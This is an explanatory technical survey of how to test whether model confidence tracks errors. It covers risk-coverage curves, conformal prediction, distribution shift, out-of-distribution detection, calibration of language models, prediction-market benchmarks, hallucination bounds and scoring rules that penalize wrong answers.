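| Share answered | Error rate, always 70% | Error rate, 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |
| 75% | 30% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

If each model answers only half of the questions, the first is right 70% of the time and the second 95%. The first model's confidence scores don't show which answers are more likely to be right, so its curve of error rate against the share of questions answered is flat. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses such a flat line as its random baseline. The area under the curve summarizes each model's result in one number, 0.30 for the first and 0.13 for the second.

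The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the second model said 99% and 85% instead of 95% and 45%, its curve would not change, although it would be badly overconfident. The difference matters when someone sets the cutoff. Suppose that handing over a question costs a fifth as much as an error, so that the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 80%:

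- The calibrated version of the second model answers the easier half, at an average cost of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.125 errors per question.
- The overconfident version answers everything, at a cost of 0.30.
- The model that always says 70% hands over everything, at a cost of 0.20.

Calibration puts the cutoff in the right place, and the ranking determines how much there is to gain from it.

A good curve shows that confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, which is only part of the error-tracking claim. For example, a model that predicts coin tosses and can tell fair coins from two-headed ones improves its curve by abstaining on the fair coins, even though its forecasts for them contain no avoidable error. To test whether a model's uncertainty tracks avoidable error, an evaluator has to compare that uncertainty with an estimate of excess risk, such as one based on repeated labels.

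*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) connects the ranking to the earlier loss predictors, which try to estimate a model's loss better than the model's own forecast does. It shows that bad ranking lowers performance by at most √(2A), where A is the best loss predictor's advantage. An advantage of 0.005 limits the drop to 0.10, whatever share of inputs the model answers. The blind spots of loss prediction described earlier also apply to this check.

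### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Engineers often want a range of values that will contain the outcome 90% or 95% of the time. Split conformal prediction produces such ranges from any model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a model, and set aside n further cases for calibration.
2. Choose a score that is higher when an outcome fits the prediction worse, such as the absolute error, or 1 minus the probability given to a label.
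3. Calculate the score for each calibration case. For a target of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest score as the limit, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the limit.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise this.)

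Conformal coverage does not require the model to be right. After unlimited training, the 90% intervals of Gopal's misspecified model contained only 75.5% of the outcomes. If the score is the distance from the predicted mean, a large calibration set raises the limit from 1.645 to about 2.33. The new intervals contain 90% of the outcomes, although the hypothesis class still does not contain the truth. A model that predicted 1,000 degrees for tomorrow's temperature would also reach 90% coverage, with extremely wide intervals. Conformal coverage therefore supports a claim about how often the intervals contain the outcome, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis class contains the truth.

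The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. This standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases.

Second, it averages over inputs. Suppose a model predicts the mean correctly, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. If the score is the absolute error, the 90% intervals extend 3.85 units in each direction for every input. They contain almost all the outcomes in the first half and only 80% in the second. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized". No method can guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the distribution. Some variants guarantee approximate coverage within groups chosen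 in advance, but they need more data.

A prediction set is also harder to act on than a calibrated probability. A set containing melanoma and psoriasis does not show which is more likely, so a doctor cannot weight the harm of each possible mistake by its probability.

Exchangeability can fail without a change in conditions. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated sensor readings. When they drew the calibration readings at random, the training data included other readings from the same engines. This made the calibration readings easier to predict than readings from a new engine, so the limit came out too low. The 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes for new engines, and 78% in the worst band of remaining life. Setting aside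 whole engines for calibration raised these figures to 96% and 90%.

### Tests under distribution shift

Each of these tests describes the population its cases came from. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known study of what happens when that population changes in 2019, measuring accuracy and calibration on increasingly corrupted inputs. Gopal's predictive checks on corrupted images used models from this study. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes the 2019 study as the standard demonstration that ensembles deteriorate least. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the same protocol with networks trained on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of separately trained networks again did best, but at the highest level of corruption its accuracy was 57.5% and its ECE was 0.206.

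In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) cite another finding from the 2019 study, that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. They found the same with satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on the features from each. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Cloud reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth.

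Thick cloud hides the ground, so some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Confidence should have fallen with accuracy, but almost every model became overconfident. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 at the third level of cloud. With temperature scaling fitted on clean images, it was still 0.403 at that level. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

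An evaluator could not have used ECE on clean images to predict which encoders would be best calibrated under cloud, because the ranking on clean images had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking at the third level of cloud. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank toward zero as the corruption increased. The area between the models' risk-coverage curves and those of a perfect ranking grew from 0.038 to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud.

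These corruptions were artificial. Lawal and colleagues instead used shifts that engineers meet in practice, and compared 12 methods for making 95% intervals on seven datasets. Under the mild shift, the new cases came mostly from one end of the range but still overlapped with the training data. Under the hard shift, the models had to predict, for example, the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, or a power plant's output in hotter weather. The table shows average coverage for five of the methods, and the width of their intervals under the hard shift as a fraction of the outcome's full range:

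| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

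The methods failed for different reasons. Models built from decision trees failed because they predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. On one dataset, they were trained on the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25% of the floor area. For 40% glazing, one of them predicted 22.8 units, the same as for 25%, when the actual average was 25.4. Most of the tree-based methods gave intervals that contained 2% to 4% of the outcomes in this test, with or without conformal calibration.

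Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, but how much depends on the assumed smoothness of the true function. Under one smoothness assumption, the intervals for a ship's engine contained every outcome but were twice as wide as the range of outcomes.

The ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but they were too narrow overall and contained only 60% of the outcomes. An evaluator would have rated this uncertainty highly from a risk-coverage curve alone, but called it a failure from coverage alone. Rescaling the intervals could correct their width, but only with outcomes from the new conditions.

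One conformal method in the benchmark is designed for shift and gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs are relatively more common in the new conditions. Its guarantee still holds when the inputs change, provided the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. When too few calibration cases resemble a new input, the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining. Under the hard shift it abstained on 85% of the cases on average. Lawal and colleagues consider this the correct response to extrapolation, but the remaining intervals could still be unreliable. For old concrete, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of the cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the outcome.

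### Low uncertainty far from the data

With synthetic data, researchers can compare a model's uncertainty with its actual error outside the training range. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated two overlapping classes of points in a plane, so they knew the true probability everywhere. They trained four kinds of neural-network method, a Gaussian process and another nonparametric Bayesian model. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test points. The researchers then tested them on points several times farther from the center than nearly all the training data, and on others farther still. The two nonparametric models became more uncertain there, but the standard neural networks did not, and most of the network methods gave an uncertainty of almost zero.

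In the outer part of one dataset, the networks' forecasts matched the true probabilities almost exactly. The input-by-input claim held there, but only because the networks' way of extrapolating suited the data. In the outer part of the other dataset, the same methods gave forecasts that were first too low and then too high. These errors barely affected the ordinary calibration figures because so few test points lie that far out.

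Some researchers hope to estimate the error on new data without labels, using how often separately trained networks disagree. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the disagreement rate is the error that the averaged model predicts for itself. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives one of them a probability of 20% when its true frequency is 70%. Two labels drawn at random from the model's forecast disagree 32% of the time (1 − (0.2² + 0.8²)), but each is wrong 62% of the time (1 − (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8)).

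The two rates match if the model is calibrated on the new data for every class, but checking this requires labels. An evaluator also can't assume that calibration carries over. Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles were less well calibrated where their members disagreed more, even on data similar to the training data.

### Detect unfamiliar inputs

A different kind of test measures how well a score separates ordinary test cases from inputs unlike the training data. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

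The standard baseline treats low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. *AOE* (2026) reports the baseline's results on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark for images that resemble the training data but show new kinds of object. The AUROC was 88% for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 80% for those trained on CIFAR-100. With a cutoff that accepts 95% of the familiar images, the baseline also accepted 48% of the unfamiliar ones for CIFAR-10 and 55% for CIFAR-100.

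Many newer detectors do much better, but some of the improvement comes from how researchers test them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors to examples of unfamiliar images and tested them in two ways. The easier test used other images from the same unfamiliar datasets. The harder one used a dataset that the detector had never seen, as happens in practice. The table gives the AUROC of a linear detector that reads the classifier's internal features, and of a simple score that needs no unfamiliar examples:

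| Familiar data | Fitted detector, same unfamiliar dataset | Fitted detector, new unfamiliar dataset | Score without fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

On CIFAR-100, fitting made the detector worse at recognizing anything new. It had mostly learned to identify particular datasets.

Researchers disagree about whether out-of-distribution detection measures a model's knowledge. Valdenegro-Toro argues that it requires accurate epistemic uncertainty, because a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reply that uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about where an input came from. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a dog if the airplane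 has some feature that separates dogs from cats. Conversely, a good model should be unsure about an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, because more than one label is reasonable. In their tests, confidence-based scores distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They also argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot solve the problem. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the distribution over parameters collapses to a point and the epistemic uncertainty disappears, but the model can still be given a picture of an airplane. Their argument holds when the familiar data determine every parameter. In Young's example with the hidden bit, the familiar data never reveal the label at the other input, so the uncertainty there remains. The hypothesis class determines which case applies, and most of the neural networks that Grefsrud and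 colleagues tested behaved as if the familiar data had determined every parameter.

Training can make a model unsure about unfamiliar inputs, but it can also reduce the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a network to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of the objects it was supposed to recognize.

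Detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly would not show that a model's uncertainty tracks its errors. Suppose a hospital's model reads 900 scans from its usual machine, with 90 errors, and 100 from a new machine, with 12 errors. A detector that flags every scan from the new machine and no others has an AUROC of 100%. But handing those scans to a doctor lowers the model's error rate only from 10.2% to 10%, because 90 of the 102 errors are on familiar scans. A risk-coverage curve for all 1,000 scans would show this small improvement, which the AUROC does not measure.

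## Apply the tests to language models

An image classifier gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, but a language model writes text and can word the same answer in many ways. Before measuring calibration error, an evaluator therefore has to decide which event the probability refers to and how to obtain it.

### The event and the source of the probability

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "It's Canberra" might give that exact sentence a probability of 12%. Of 50 sampled answers, 30 might mean Canberra, 15 Sydney and 5 Melbourne. If the user also asks how sure the model is, it might write "95%".

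The 12% is a forecast about wording. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a probability like this may be low because the model doesn't know the answer or because the answer can be phrased in many good ways. Token probabilities are most useful when one token is the whole answer, as in multiple-choice questions.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sample many answers to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. If a model is semantically calibrated, then among questions with 70% confidence, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

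The 95% is a stated confidence, a number that the model generates like any other text. Researchers can also ask for one before the model starts work. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, asks each model five times for its chance of success, averages the replies, and compares the average with the results of repeated attempts. An evaluator can use these attempts like repeated labels.

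These probabilities can have very different calibration errors, even for the same model and questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also separates the method that produces a confidence score from any later adjustment of it. An evaluator should report both.

### Pretrained models are often calibrated

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in suitable formats. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning.

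Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to open-ended answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were semantically calibrated when they answered directly. Small models were calibrated too, although they answered fewer questions correctly.

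Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation builds on the earlier result that a predictor is calibrated when no relabeling of its outputs would lower a proper loss. Here, a relabeling shifts probability toward or away from the model's most common answer. To make this shift while writing one token at a time, the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts, but it doesn't need to identify the right answer. They prove the link between calibration and loss, but the claim that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement is partly conjecture.

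Researchers tested the conjecture by training small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

The theory does not imply that a model will be calibrated after training with other objectives. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward intended to prevent this loss of calibration by making agreement among sampled answers track their correctness.

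Written reasoning can also break semantic calibration, because the model may be unable to predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when well under 100% of the samples gave that answer.

But this verdict depends on which event the confidence refers to. If 60% of a model's sampled answers to a question agree and that majority answer is right, 60% is too low a confidence for the majority answer. But it is exactly the chance that a single sampled answer is right, which is what matters to a user who sees only one.

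### Stated confidence in newer models

Most users of commercial models don't see token probabilities or repeated samples, so recent studies often test the confidence that models state. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. These errors can partly cancel in an overall average.

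*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model did not have the best score. Scores generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester, while several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline.

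Brier scores are hard to compare across models because each model forecasts its own correctness, so the event being forecast differs. On four-option questions, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.19. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Both are calibrated, and the guesser scores better only because being wrong 75% of the time is more predictable than being right 60% of the time. A fairer baseline for each model is the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence.

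Research problems are a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each, then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. The probabilities separated the conjectures it settled from the rest with an AUROC of 0.714. This makes them useful for deciding which problem to try first, but AUROC, like a risk-coverage curve, depends only on the order of the probabilities and doesn't measure their calibration.

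Many evaluations still omit calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes work that reports dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

### KalshiBench

Models may have seen the answers to ordinary test questions during training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) avoids this problem with KalshiBench, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions settled after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The topics included sports, politics and companies, and 40% of the outcomes were "yes".

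The five models' reported ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score (0.227) than a constant forecast at the base rate (0.241). Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have superseded all five, so these results describe late 2025.

They also depend on what the models meant by their numbers. The prompt asked for an answer and for the probability that the outcome would be "yes". It then told the models to be right about 70% of the time when they were 70% confident, which describes confidence in their own answer. A model that answers "no" should give "yes" a probability below 50%. Nel's published counts show that most of the models often did not:

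| Model | Accuracy | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points |

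GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%. The numbers were almost certainly its confidence in its own answers, but the scoring treated them as the probability of "yes", so a correct and confident "no" counted as a bad error. When the number was at least 90%, the outcome was "yes" only 34% of the time, but answers with more than 90% confidence were right 72% of the time.

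The last column compares confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy, which avoids most of the confusion. All five models were still overconfident, but much less so than the ECE figures suggest. The Brier scores also change when recalculated from Nel's averages, to about 0.22 for Claude and DeepSeek, 0.24 for Kimi, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Qwen. DeepSeek would then also beat the base-rate forecast, and Kimi would roughly match that forecast.

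Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, based mainly on GPT-5.2 having the highest ECE. The evidence for this is weak, because if we read the numbers as confidence in the answer, GPT-5.2 is less overconfident on average than Qwen.

### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a calibrated language model would state some falsehoods, or "hallucinate", even if its training data were perfect. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

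Suppose a model's training data consists of a million true sentences about lunches, and 20% of them state a fact that appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share to estimate that about 20% of future true sentences will describe lunches absent from the data. A model whose output matches the language as a whole must also describe unseen lunches about 20% of the time. But the training data doesn't show which of those lunches really happened, and nearly all the possible ones didn't, so most of these descriptions will be false.

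For 99% of training sets, the simplest version of the bound is

false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. If there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact, a perfectly calibrated model in the lunch example states a falsehood at least 19% of the time.

The proof makes four main assumptions:

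- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- The training documents contain no falsehoods.
- Possible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version allows some variation.

The bound also assumes that the world does not change and that the model writes without a prompt. It gives little information about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. With unlimited training data about a fixed, finite set of facts, every fact would appear repeatedly and the bound would fall to zero. But in many real collections, a steady fraction of items appears only once, no matter how large the collection grows.

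Here "calibrated" has the unusual meaning that, among statements the model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real language equals that probability. This condition applies to what the model writes, not to the confidence it states. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about an obscure lunch violates the condition, yet any confidence it states can still be perfectly calibrated. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that developers must choose between truthful answers and calibrated confidence.

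In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to prompts and to training data that contain "I don't know". They stress that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and declines all others never states a falsehood.

They also give an example of error caused by the hypothesis class. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, the best it can do is give "her mind" and "his mind" 50% each. Those probabilities are calibrated, like the earlier constant forecast of 0.5, but half the completions are wrong, and more training data cannot help.

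### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

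Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how this affects efforts to reduce errors. They asked four models 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. In a second condition, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors:

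| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with consistency check | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut the number of wrong answers for every model, by about two-thirds for three of them. It also lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it.

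Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then an answer with probability c of being right scores c − L(1 − c) points on average. The model should therefore answer only if c is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. With the rules stated, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

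Penalizing wrong answers also tests calibration without requiring models to state their confidence. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero on average at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained from every question. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

Users rarely state a penalty, though, so good results on such a test do not show that a model will judge the stakes correctly in ordinary use.

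### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model asked "When did the war end?" might answer 1918 half the time and 1945 the other half because it doesn't know which war the user means. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the general point that a model can know the answer and still give several valid responses. A test that treats disagreement among answers as a sign of error will wrongly flag such questions.

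*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tries to separate the two causes. One of its approaches estimates how ambiguous a question is and adjusts the uncertainty score accordingly before deciding which answers to reject. An evaluator can also make the question more specific and sample again. If the answers to "When did the First World War end?" all agree, the earlier disagreement came from the wording. If they still differ, the model probably lacks the fact. When several people have answered each question independently, the pair method described earlier can separate the causes without rewritten questions.

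Conversely, a model's answers may agree only because of how the question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning can shift the distribution of answers, which impairs calibration. Fifty samples from one wording cannot reveal this shift, so the paper's remedy is to vary the wording while keeping the meaning the same.

Grading has to allow for ambiguity too. If a user asks about "phones" and means landlines, a good answer about cell phones may count as wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their definition of error does not cover such hidden context.

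### An audit of one model

Nel's published results for Claude Opus 4.5 are detailed enough for a small audit. The model's stated numbers mostly follow the prompt, so the first test treats each number as the forecast probability that the outcome is "yes".

The reported expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.120, calculated from 300 questions in ten equal-width bins. If a perfectly calibrated model made the same forecasts, its ECE would average about 0.06 by chance and exceed about 0.08 in one sample in 20. The model is therefore miscalibrated. Subtracting the estimated effect of noise gives an ECE of about 0.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.15. This assumes the questions are independent, although some come in related pairs. Most of the error is in forecasts above 50%, which averaged 72%, while only 58% of the outcomes for those questions were "yes".

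The model's Brier score is 0.014 better than that of a constant forecast at the base rate, but the standard error of this difference is also about 0.014. The sample is too small to show that the model is better.

Confidence is useful for abstention if it predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Always stating 69%, the model's overall accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.213, while the model's own confidence scores about 0.217. Its choice of answer contains some information, but its confidence in that answer is not measurably better than one fixed number. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

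**Subjects.** The next table compares the model's Brier score in each subject with that of a constant forecast at the subject's own base rate. "Mentions" are questions about what public figures will say:

| Subject | Questions | Accuracy | Model's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 83 | 76% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 79% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Politics and companies | 85 | 65% | 0.265 | 0.246 |
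| Elections | 24 | 75% | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Mentions | 19 | 53% | 0.357 | 0.233 |
| Crypto | 11 | 36% | 0.240 | 0.198 |

The model did better than the constant forecast in sports and entertainment and worse in the other subjects shown. Its accuracy on elections was among the higher ones, but always forecasting the base rate of 21% would have scored slightly better. The smaller groups have too few questions for firm conclusions, and a forecaster would not know each base rate in advance. The split still suggests which subjects to test with more questions. A full audit would also compare confidence with accuracy within each subject.

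**Abstention.** The model was wrong on 31% of all questions, 27% of those where its confidence was above 70%, 23% of those above 80% and 21% of those above 90%. Its confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model averages −0.23 points per question when it answers everything. Answers with confidence above 80% gain about 0.08 points each, so a cutoff there is slightly better than abstaining from every question. The model should break even at 75% confidence, but its answers with confidence above 70% lose an average of 0.08 points each.

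If a wrong answer loses nine points, even the answers with confidence above 90% lose more than one point on average, because only 79% of them are right. Recalibration would lower their stated confidence to about 79%, which is below the required 90%, so the model would abstain from these questions too.
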